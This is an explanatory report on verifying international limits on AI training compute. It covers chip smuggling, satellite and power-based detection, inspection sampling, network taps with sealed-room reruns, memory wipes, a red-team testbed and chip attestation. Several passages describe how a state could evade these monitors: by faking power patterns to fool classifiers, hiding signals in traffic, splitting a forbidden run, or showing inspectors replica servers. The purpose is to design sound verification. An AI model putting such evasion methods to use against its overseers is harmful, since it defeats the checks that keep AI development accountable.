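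Single schemes have allegedly moved more chips than the hidden site would need. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, through a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of it reached China. If the charges are true, people inside a supplier helped falsify the trail that a verifier would rely on. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company over a further $300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes that used relabelled goods, legitimate-looking companies and stops in Southeast Asia.

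One case happens to match the worked example. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, according to press figures that Epoch AI quotes. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China. The gap is 37% of the company's imports, so even rough records would show it, but it would be only 5% of a national total. Verifiers would do better to reconcile chip records buyer by buyer than country by country.

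Chip smuggling also creates a discrepancy in another country's account. If the state in the worked case obtained its 50,000 chips through Singapore, its own balance would be zero but Singapore's would not. Only a balance that included every transit country would show the loss, and 15,200 chips is less than 0.1% of the world's stock. Matching serial numbers would still work if all those countries kept registers.

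Customs data can reveal the transit routes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The discrepancy is visible only because Chinese customs officers recorded the imports, and a government running a secret site could tell them not to. An unusual flow can also have an innocent explanation. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose by 366% in the year to March 2025, and Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia might be smuggling chips or simply building data centres. By then, the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

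For chips sold before the agreement, the verifier would have to reconstruct years of sales and resales. Owners also lease chips, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes Chinese-owned companies in the United States that leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. An old invoice would show the first buyer but might not help the verifier find the chip.

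Chips that the inspected state makes itself are even harder to account for, because the state writes the production records. If it made a fifth of its 1,050,000 chips, and the verifier's estimate of that fifth had a standard error of 10%, that alone would be an error of 21,000 chips, more than the whole balance allows. For China the problem is limited for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei has to buy memory abroad, the verifier can also use the sellers' records to work out the maximum number of chips Huawei can finish.

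### Looking for the building

Satellite imagery can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment, without relying on anyone's records. A building for 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

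The test results are encouraging but limited. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the only four smaller ones. In a broader survey, Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents and located sites that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

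The hidden site would draw about 50 MW, five times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but the smaller version with 5,000 chips would fall below that level. The satellite results also come from data centres that nobody was trying to hide. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a lake or put the chips inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

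Electricity use narrows the search but cannot identify the hidden site on its own, because some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw a high, steady load day and night, as AI chips do. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 MW, more than the hidden site would need. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every unexplained heavy user, including all aluminium smelters. They add that a state can bury its power lines, but satellites would detect the digging.

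### People who know

Inspectors looking for secret nuclear facilities rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and intercepted messages as well as satellites. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that secret AI research would be harder to spot than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint. A 50 MW site has such a footprint, but an agency that learns of one from a spy may be unable to share its evidence.

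Rewards can persuade insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Three informants shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. They were reporting a company to a government that wanted the information, whereas in the worked case the government is the offender and may detain the informant's family. Scher suggests offering asylum to relatives too, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, in case the state cuts off other contact.

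Experts disagree about how useful these methods are. Scher and colleagues rate each one by how much it would help foreign verifiers find clusters of different sizes.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain tracking | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | – |
| Electricity use | Very | Very | – | – |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
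| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |

The ratings are judgements, and those for whistleblower programmes and supply-chain tracking look generous. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. The smuggling cases suggest that current supply-chain tracking can lose tens of thousands of chips at a time.

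### The two violations at this stage

The chance of exposing the hidden site depends largely on how the state obtained its chips. If the state bought them openly and then left them off the register, the suppliers' lists would probably reveal the omission. If it smuggled them in or made them at home, the verifier would depend on satellites, spies and informants, any of which might succeed. The state could also register the 50,000 chips as sitting in its declared centres. The records would then agree, and inspectors would have to check the racks in person to discover that the chips were missing.

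Detection might also come late. Even the 58-day run, ten times the cap, could start and finish between two quarterly updates. The best opportunity to catch it is earlier, while the state is still buying chips and constructing the building.

These checks would find almost nothing if a state misused registered chips, because the serial numbers would match and the building's location would be known. Electricity bills might expose a state that reported the centre as idle, since twelve days of training on 25,000 chips takes about 7,000 megawatt-hours. A more careful state would report permitted work, such as several smaller runs or answering customers' questions, which a monthly bill could not distinguish from one forbidden run.

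Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of what its chips do, so that a verifier could see whether enough chip-hours were left over for a violation. But the prover writes the log, and at this stage nobody can test whether an entry is true. To catch a false entry, the verifier would need a tip from someone who worked on the run.

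## On-site visits

Someone has to check the racks in person to confirm that the chips listed in a register are there. Ansari calls this the most straightforward form of verification. Its main weaknesses are that it takes a lot of labour and normally covers only the hours when inspectors are in the building.

Wasil and colleagues distinguish several arrangements for on-site inspection. Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites, on a schedule or at random. They make challenge visits at short notice to places where another party suspects a violation. Under permanent presence, inspectors are at a site at all times.

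### A routine visit, step by step

One detailed procedure comes from export control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out how American officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are still where the buyer said. Baker has adapted nuclear inspection methods to data centres. Combining the two, a treaty visit might go like this:

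1. Notice. The operator sends the inspectors its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will escort them. Nuclear inspectors can enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in states that have accepted stricter rules.
2. Entry. The inspectors check the escorts' identities against the list. They also watch the exits, so that nobody can move chips out of a room before they reach it.
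3. Counting. They count the racks and chips and compare the building with its plans, looking for rooms that the plans leave out.
4. Sampling. Only now do they say which serial numbers they want to see. They choose these at random, and the operator has to lead them to each chip.
5. Looking for tampering. They examine labels and casings, and test whether the machines work.
6. Sealing. They put numbered seals on equipment that should stay closed until the next visit.
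7. Interviews. They question staff, preferably one at a time.
8. Leaving. They take time-stamped photographs and write a report that lists every discrepancy and the operator's explanation for it.

The tampering check matters because someone has allegedly fooled inspectors already. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors say the defendants had shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that chip makers often also burn the serial number into the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could check a running chip's identity using its built-in key, which is harder to forge than a sticker.

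Seals keep the findings of a visit useful for longer, because a broken seal shows that someone has opened the equipment since. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, checks about 25,000 seals a year. A data centre is harder to seal than a store of uranium, since technicians need to reach the machines. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a centre with 25,000 chips would replace about two a week, and each replacement could mean breaking a seal. Cameras would help show what the technicians did, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors install their own and point them at the chips.

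Interviews can uncover information that inspecting the hardware would not. Inspectors might ask several technicians separately which jobs ran last month, then compare the answers with each other and with the operator's log. Baker and colleagues think inconsistencies could reveal a violation, but they call the method's effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could also abuse them. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, officials from a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Their presence protects the researcher from foreign interrogators, but few people would report their own government in front of its officials.

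### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to read a million serial numbers. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing or fake, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is fine is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one problem is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A 95% chance of finding a problem takes 59 checks if 5% of the chips have one, and 299 if 1% do. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

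In the worked case, the state might register its 50,000 extra chips at declared centres but keep them at the hidden site. One listed chip in 21 would then be missing from its rack, so inspectors would need 62 checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, the same number as for a comparison with the suppliers' lists. For the smaller hidden site with 5,000 chips, they would need 601 checks. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could complete either sample in less than a year.

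This calculation assumes that inspectors can sample from the whole list, and so can visit any of the 40 centres. If the treaty limits the number of visits, the state can concentrate its false entries at a few centres. Suppose it lists 50,000 chips at each of two centres that hold only 25,000 each. Five checks at either centre would have a 97% chance of finding a missing chip, but checks at the other 38 would find none. Inspectors who visited 18 different centres in a year would have a 70% chance of visiting at least one of the two.

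The inspectors also have to keep their sample secret until they are inside, because an operator who learned it earlier could fetch the chips from a hidden site. Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper check in which the verifier names some chips at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy. The deadline makes it hard to produce chips that have been smuggled abroad, but the check would work badly against the state in the worked case, which could fetch the chips from its own hidden site.

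### Why a visitor would miss a forbidden run

All these checks establish what the chips are and where they are, but not what they compute. Timing makes this worse. Missing chips stay missing, so inspectors can discover them on any day of the year, whereas a forbidden run ends and may leave nothing for a visitor to see. In the worked case, the misuse run lasts 11.6 days. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If inspectors spread 18 visits at random over the year and over the 40 centres, the chance that one of them reaches the right centre during the run is about:

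18 × (11.6 ÷ 365) × (1 ÷ 40) = 1.4%

Inspectors have a 13% chance of arriving during a run ten times the cap, which takes 116 days. For a 95% chance of arriving during the shorter run, they would need to make about 3,800 random visits a year to this one country. By Baker's figures, the IAEA carries out about 2,900 a year worldwide.

Even an inspector who arrived on the right day would see only that 25,000 machines were busy, and that would not expose the state unless it had reported the centre as idle.

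A later visit could still expose the run if the chips kept a record that the state couldn't alter. In Shavit's scheme, new firmware would create this record by saving a fingerprint of the part of the model held in a chip's memory, at random moments about ten days apart on average. An inspector would match the chip's serial number, read the stored fingerprints and check that nobody had tampered with the logging. The state would then have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint.

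Suppose the state trained to twice the cap, so the run continued for 11.6 days after breaking the rule. In that time, about 69% of the 25,000 chips would save at least one incriminating fingerprint, and those chips make up 1.7% of the state's total. By the sampling formula, 174 random checks would have a 95% chance of including one of them, even weeks after the run had ended. Visits in the first years of an agreement could not work this way, because the chips now in use don't keep such logs.

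### Inspectors who stay

Stationing inspectors permanently at all 40 centres would raise the chance that one is in the building during the run from 1.4% to 100%. They would notice if a supposedly idle centre was running or technicians were taking chips away.

Inspectors could also check a data centre's wiring, in person and through cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' text questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. The restriction would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

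Without such a restriction, an inspector who sees busy machines every day still doesn't know what they are doing. Instruments would help a little. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a method for recognising training from power readings, which flagged 95% of the runs in one set of tests within three hours and 87% in a harder set after a day. A resident inspector has time to take such readings, but detecting a training run doesn't establish whether it is larger than the treaty allows.

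Reading the code would reveal much more. If the state had disguised its forbidden run as three unrelated smaller ones, an inspector could see whether the second started from the model the first had saved.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require continuous on-site verification from the beginning, at every declared cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Its article on chip use lists the methods that the agreement's technical body could choose from:

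- inspectors in person
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips, including some that can disable them remotely
- the operator's declarations of what the chips are running
- rerunning declared workloads.

The body could also limit how fast chips communicate or calculate, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify. Another article would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before any training run above 10²² FLOP could start.

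Rerunning part of a declared job is the most direct way to check the operator's claims about it. The operator has to provide the code, the data and some saved intermediate results. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 250 chips about 12 days. Finding somewhere to rerun the code is harder, because both sides must trust the computers there not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs accounted for all the time the chips were running.

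### Visits to suspected sites

Scher and colleagues propose challenge visits for sites that a state has left off its register. A party could request a visit if it had credible information about a violation, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search anyone who left. The host and the accuser would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 challenge visits a year.

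A day's warning probably wouldn't be enough for the state in the worked case to avoid detection. At eight chips per server, its 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers, which it could hardly remove without the officials at the gate noticing. It could erase the training records, but the undeclared building would itself be a violation.

But twenty visits a year are too few for a search. Checking just the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States would take seven years, so the accuser needs to know roughly where to look. Baker found four countries in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

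A more serious weakness of the draft is that a challenge visit needs the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council. The first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Refusing would look suspicious, but a government that was complying might also refuse, to protect an ordinary military secret. A treaty with many members could let visits go ahead unless a large majority objected. Two rivals can't form a majority without each other, so the host would have to give up its veto in advance.

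### Staff, secrecy and sovereignty

Occasional visits would cause little disruption. Baker assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, so 62 checks would take up 6,200 chip-days, or less than 0.002% of the state's yearly capacity. A permanent presence would be more demanding. Scher and colleagues note that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The same arrangement at 40 data centres would take 80 people, who couldn't cover every night and weekend. Keeping two on duty around the clock would take about ten people per site, or 400 altogether, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021.

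Foreign inspectors might also be spies. They could learn how a data centre is laid out and protected, and might see what it is being used for or plant a device. The draft by Scher and colleagues does little to ease this concern, because it would give everything the inspectors learned to separate American and Chinese verification teams, which would build on the two countries' intelligence services.

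Arms-control negotiators usually propose "managed access", where the host controls how inspectors see a site as long as they can still answer the agreed question. The host might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep visitors to a fixed route. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors with enough access to rule out a forbidden run but not enough to see exactly which tasks the chips are performing. At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less access and use more automatic equipment, though they concede that other parties might find the difference unfair. Shavit suggests removing the storage from the sampled machines and taking it to a neutral building, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. This has the same flaw as shipping chips to an embassy, because the state could bring the hardware from anywhere.

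Managed access works well for counting chips, because a serial number reveals very little. It helps much less against misuse, because inspectors most need to see the running code, which is also what the host most wants to hide.

Many governments would object on principle to giving foreign officials a right to enter their buildings. Baker replies that states have accepted similar intrusions on their sovereignty before. Nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But those governments feared nuclear war, and Baker thought in 2023 that states would probably accept less intrusion over AI, which was a smaller worry for them. Video tours are less intrusive than visits, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest having the inspector direct the camera and make unexpected requests.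 They still rate video as less effective, partly because a state could use AI to generate false footage as the inspector watches.

### What visits would find in the worked case

Visits would make it risky for the state to falsely list the hidden site's 50,000 chips at declared centres. It would do better to leave them off the register. Exposing the site would then take a tip and a challenge visit that the state couldn't block, but a team that got inside could easily prove the violation.

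Eighteen routine visits a year would almost certainly fail to catch a state misusing a declared centre. Stationing inspectors there permanently would at least prevent the state from reporting the centre as idle. The state would then have to invent a permitted job to explain the activity, and inspectors could disprove the story only by reading the code or rerunning the work, which is the access a rival is least likely to grant.

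A state that expected such visits would therefore have good reason to cheat in one of its declared centres. It would take six days longer to reach the cap with 25,000 chips instead of 50,000, but it would have no secret purchases or construction to hide.

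## Monitoring equipment added to existing data centres

Retrofitted monitoring equipment checks what the chips in a data centre actually do. Devices on the cables and power supplies record the chips' activity, and computers in a sealed room later rerun small samples of the work, so no foreign official has to see the code. The AI chips don't need to be modified, and the checks don't rely on the chips' own reports.

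*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a system in full, from the cabling to the final verdict. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft, partly so that specialists will point out its mistakes. The design assumes the hardest case, in which two rival governments have the best hackers in the world and the full help of their own companies.

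### From the cable to the verdict

The design groups AI chips into pods and closes every route in or out of a pod except a monitored cable. Its commitments are hashes, or digital fingerprints, which change completely if a single character of the data changes.

1. Copying. All traffic in or out of the pod passes through a network tap, a device that copies it. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading. The tap can't tell a customer's question from a software update, because it sees only a stream of bytes.
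2. Committing. The tap computes a fingerprint for each batch of traffic and sends the verifier only the fingerprints. The prover receives an identical copy of that signal.
3. Storing. The prover keeps the traffic itself. It also writes a list of what each stretch of fingerprints stands for, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
4. Challenging. At any later date, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the matching data, and altered data would give the wrong fingerprint.
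5. Recomputing. The room holds at least three computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each reruns the work and checks whether it gives the recorded result and obeys the rules.
6. Answering. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short answer leaves the room and both sides see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

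Because the fingerprints last, the verifier can re-examine old records with better software, so a cheating state would have to guess what that software might detect.

Messages can also carry hidden information in their timing or in little-used parts of their address labels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, and a filter to remove these hidden signals. Researchers have built such a filter from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need one whose functions are fixed in the hardware, so that nobody could reprogram it. Cankaya reports that nobody has made one yet.

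### What each side has to trust

In this system, each government relies on its own computers and checks what the other's devices send out, so the two never have to trust the same chip. Both sides inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that joins glass fibres so that the same light reaches two receivers. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

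| Step | What the prover relies on | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Splitters that contain only glass | Guards, cameras and sensors, to make sure nothing bypasses the tap |
| Committing | Its own recalculation of every fingerprint | Its own tap |
| Storing | Its own storage | The mathematics of the fingerprints |
| Challenging | A one-way link that lets nothing out of the room | Its own random choice |
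| Recomputing | Its own computer, and the sealing of the room | Its own computer |
| Answering | Its own computer, which has to agree first | Its own computer, which also has to agree |

A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya would therefore let each side's secure computer send the heavy computation to ordinary AI hardware, but withhold the result the prover claimed. A sabotaged machine couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't have the claimed result to copy.

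The sealed room is the most sensitive place for the prover because the verifier's devices handle model weights and customers' data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The verifier's computer could also be programmed to leak one bit by disagreeing, since the resulting silence is itself a signal. The parties would therefore have to limit how many such faults they tolerate.

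Leaks from the AI servers are less urgent. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep secret transmissions, for example by radio or through the power lines, below some thousands of bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would take about 250 years.

The verifier's main worry is that traffic could bypass the tap. Only people and cameras on site can rule that out, so this stage still needs the inspections from the previous one.

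### Repeating a computation exactly

Rerunning a computation is a useful check only if the same computation gives the same result each time, and AI computations often don't. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of an AI chip's many additions can depend on how many customers' requests it is processing together.

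If the verifier demands an exact match, it will accuse honest states. If it tolerates differences, the prover can hide information in them. Cankaya's solution is to record everything that affects the rounding:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the prover divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the last changes while a model answers questions. Software can use this record to reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, using software that is not yet optimised for speed.

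Cankaya cites two other methods. Verde fixes the order of the additions so that several kinds of Nvidia chip produce bit-identical results. DiFR allows small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer. All three demonstrations concern models answering questions. To check a cap on training, the verifier would have to repeat training steps in which thousands of chips combine their results, and there is less evidence that this works.

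Some mismatches will still have innocent causes: hardware failures and software bugs. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed.

### How much work to repeat

Inspectors could not realistically make the 3,800 random visits a year needed to catch the forbidden run. Computers could make that many random checks of the stored records, with the same 95% chance of hitting the run, even after it had ended.

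If each check repeats one minute of a whole centre's work, the 3,800 checks would take 95 million chip-minutes, enough to keep about 180 chips busy all year. If rerunning the work took ten times as much computing as the original, it would need about 1,800 chips, still less than 0.2% of the state's total. If one in 1,000 checks of honestly reported work failed for technical reasons, the checks would produce about four false alarms a year to investigate.

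The calculation assumes that a minute of forbidden training looks wrong when the computers rerun it. A clever disguise could make it look right.

### Where to put the taps

Taps on the cables that leave a data centre record customers' questions, the model's answers and any files that enter or leave, but not the data sent between the chips inside. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre.

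Taps on the internal network would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably have to record random samples because the internal traffic is so heavy. For the $30 billion of chips in the worked case, outside taps would cost under $3 million and internal ones $60–450 million, or somewhat more with the buildings included.

Even internal taps miss traffic below the level at which they are installed, so taps on the cables between racks don't record traffic that stays within one rack or server. Chips that are close together usually communicate over copper wires, which can't be split like glass fibre. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, which requires help from the companies that make the network parts. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

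For a cap on training, the verifier can partly avoid this problem by keeping each pod small. A forbidden run inside a pod of 250 chips would go unseen, but it would need 10²⁵ ÷ (250 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 100 million seconds, or more than three years, to reach the cap. To go faster, the state would have to connect pods through the taps. Small pods suit centres that answer questions, because each pod can hold a complete model. Permitted training needs far more chips working together, so in a training centre the verifier might have to draw the monitored boundary around the whole cluster or use the expensive internal taps.

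### Power meters and classifiers

Power meters are simpler than taps and can help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, which taps do not settle. Baker and colleagues describe this as a separate layer. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work to check that it is genuine, adds up how much computing all the declared work should have taken, and compares the total with an estimate from the meters.

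The comparison is only as accurate as the estimate. If readings could be 10% off without raising an alarm, the state in the worked case could hide the work of 2,500 chips in one centre and reach the cap in 116 days. If it could spread one run over all 40 centres, it could hide the work of 100,000 chips and reach the cap in three days. Training over long distances is difficult today, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes, as a precaution, that it will become practical with little loss of efficiency. Outside taps would help here, because data exchanged between the centres would have to pass through them.

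Meter readings can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to compute and pause together, which makes the power draw swing, whereas customers' questions arrive unevenly. The classifier mentioned in the section on visits uses power readings to recognise training. Another, by Hausenloy and Li, uses a language model to judge from power, memory, temperature and chip activity readings whether the chips are training a model and how large that model is. Cankaya lists such classifiers' resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem. A state that knew which patterns the classifier relied on could smooth out the power swings by running pointless calculations during the pauses.

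The verifier could therefore use a classifier's verdict to decide which hours to rerun first, but the verdict could hardly count as proof under a treaty.

### A data centre that both sides control

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, propose a similar system. The main difference is that the checks would run in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Single-purpose devices in the prover's network would again produce fingerprints of the traffic, and the prover would later send the data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Neither side could see the other's data.

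The verifier may have secrets to protect as well. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A prover that saw the tests in advance could also train its models to pass them.

With sealed rooms on site, confidential data never leaves the prover's buildings, even in encrypted form. But the state in the worked example would need 40 rooms, and the verifier's equipment might leak data from any of them. A single neutral centre shared by the parties would be easier to guard, but it would gather samples of a country's most valuable secrets in one place, and the parties would first have to agree where to build it.

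The two proposals also differ on trust in chips. Harack and colleagues think states could produce simple monitoring devices together, in older factories whose technology is less secret, or test finished devices without taking them apart. Cankaya advises against trying to build general-purpose processors that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a saboteur can corrupt a chip by changing its chemical make-up without altering its layout. A tap that only computes fingerprints might be simple enough to produce jointly, but the computers that rerun AI models are not. A neutral data centre would therefore probably also need separate machines from each side, unless zero-knowledge proofs came to require little enough computation to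 replace it.

Harack and colleagues estimate that producing and installing devices outside the chips could take as little as several months of focused work. They expect reliable checks on what data centres compute to take a few years of serious effort, and say that the cost and difficulty of fingerprinting traffic on a large scale are still unclear.

### The first pilots

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company, is building a small version of the tap-and-rerun system. The small version combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to the company's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

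Amodo Design has published results for a supporting technique, the memory wipe, which would stop a prover from hiding a half-trained model in a machine's memory between two declared jobs. To prove the wipe, the verifier has the machine fill its whole memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for some of them at random under a tight time limit. The machine can answer in time only if it stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes* estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes if the tray had no disks. With 15 terabytes of disk, it could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 0.4% of the machine's time without disks and 14% with them. Amodo has not run the full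 GB200 test, and wants to find out whether data centres could keep their disks outside the trays.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the startup Lucid Computing, focuses more on finding out how such systems fail. It sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The institute also runs the red team, which tries to defeat the equipment. It writes the attack plan without showing it to Lucid, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The attackers will try, among other things, to falsify power readings, fake the chips' reports about themselves and smuggle data through the network.

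The equipment has to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, the margin used in the example above. It must also detect when somebody moves the chips or sends more data than the rules allow. Lucid's first set-up relies partly on chip attestation and does not keep full copies of the traffic, so its results will provide only limited evidence about the design Cankaya describes.

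Lucid Computing says this is not yet good enough for a treaty. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of the 25,000 in one centre of the worked case, and nobody has worked out how to install devices on that scale and check that each one is where it should be. Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that methods for rerunning work had advanced a lot, but that the security of the rerunning computers and the installation of taps were behind schedule, and that attack tests of the rerunning method had not begun.

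### What the equipment would find in the worked case

If the state trained in a declared centre and reported it as idle, a power meter would expose it almost at once.

The state might instead report that the centre was answering customers' questions. It could use 1,000 chips to answer real questions and train a model on the other 24,000. Every answer the verifier sampled would be genuine, and rerunning them would reveal nothing wrong. But the answers would account for only 4% of the computing implied by the centre's power readings. The state would also have to move the trained model out of the centre or use it there. Either way, the taps would record traffic that no approved model could have produced.

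The hardest disguise to detect splits the forbidden run into three permitted ones. Every step is real training, honestly recorded, so 3,800 random checks could all pass. The verifier would have to check how each run began. A new run should start from random numbers, and the prover can show how it generated them. If the second run started from the model saved by the first, rerunning its opening steps would reveal a starting model that the prover couldn't explain. Checking the start of each of the three runs would therefore be more useful here than thousands of random checks. These checks work only if the starting model has to pass a tap, which is why the memory wipes matter.

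This stage is the first that could reliably detect misuse, provided that the equipment works as planned and the state allows it into every centre. Misuse could still go undetected during installation. If technicians equipped one centre a week, the last would go without equipment for most of a year, and the forbidden run needs only 12 days. Resident inspectors would have to monitor the centres still waiting.

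The hidden site has no taps or meters, because nobody outside the state knows where it is. The verifier would still need sales records, satellites or an informant to find it. A state that expects only visits has good reason to cheat in a declared centre. Once all 40 declared centres have working monitors, the hidden site becomes the safer place to cheat, despite the cost of buying the chips and concealing the building.

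## Chip attestation

Chip attestation uses a signed report from inside the AI chip as evidence, instead of readings from equipment around it. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give smaller margins of error than any other method. For instance, a circuit inside the chip could count work that a power meter can only estimate. The method is vulnerable because the chip sits in the prover's building, where the prover can open it up.

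### How a chip reports on itself

1. Manufacture. The maker burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.
2. Start-up. The chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of its low-level software as it loads. Nvidia's H100 also checks that this software carries a valid signature, as Ansari notes.
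3. Challenge. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The report has to contain this number, so the prover can't send an old report from a time when the chip was running something else.
4. Report. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints.
5. Check. The verifier uses the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

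Nvidia already does much of this in Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips. A small program on each server collects the signed fingerprints daily or on demand. Nvidia's servers compare them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the software, and the owner sees a pass or a fail.

Passing attestation means that a particular Nvidia chip is running unmodified low-level software. The result is reliable only if the manufacturer is honest, because a manufacturer that wanted to help its government could certify keys for chips that don't exist.

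### From one chip to a whole training run

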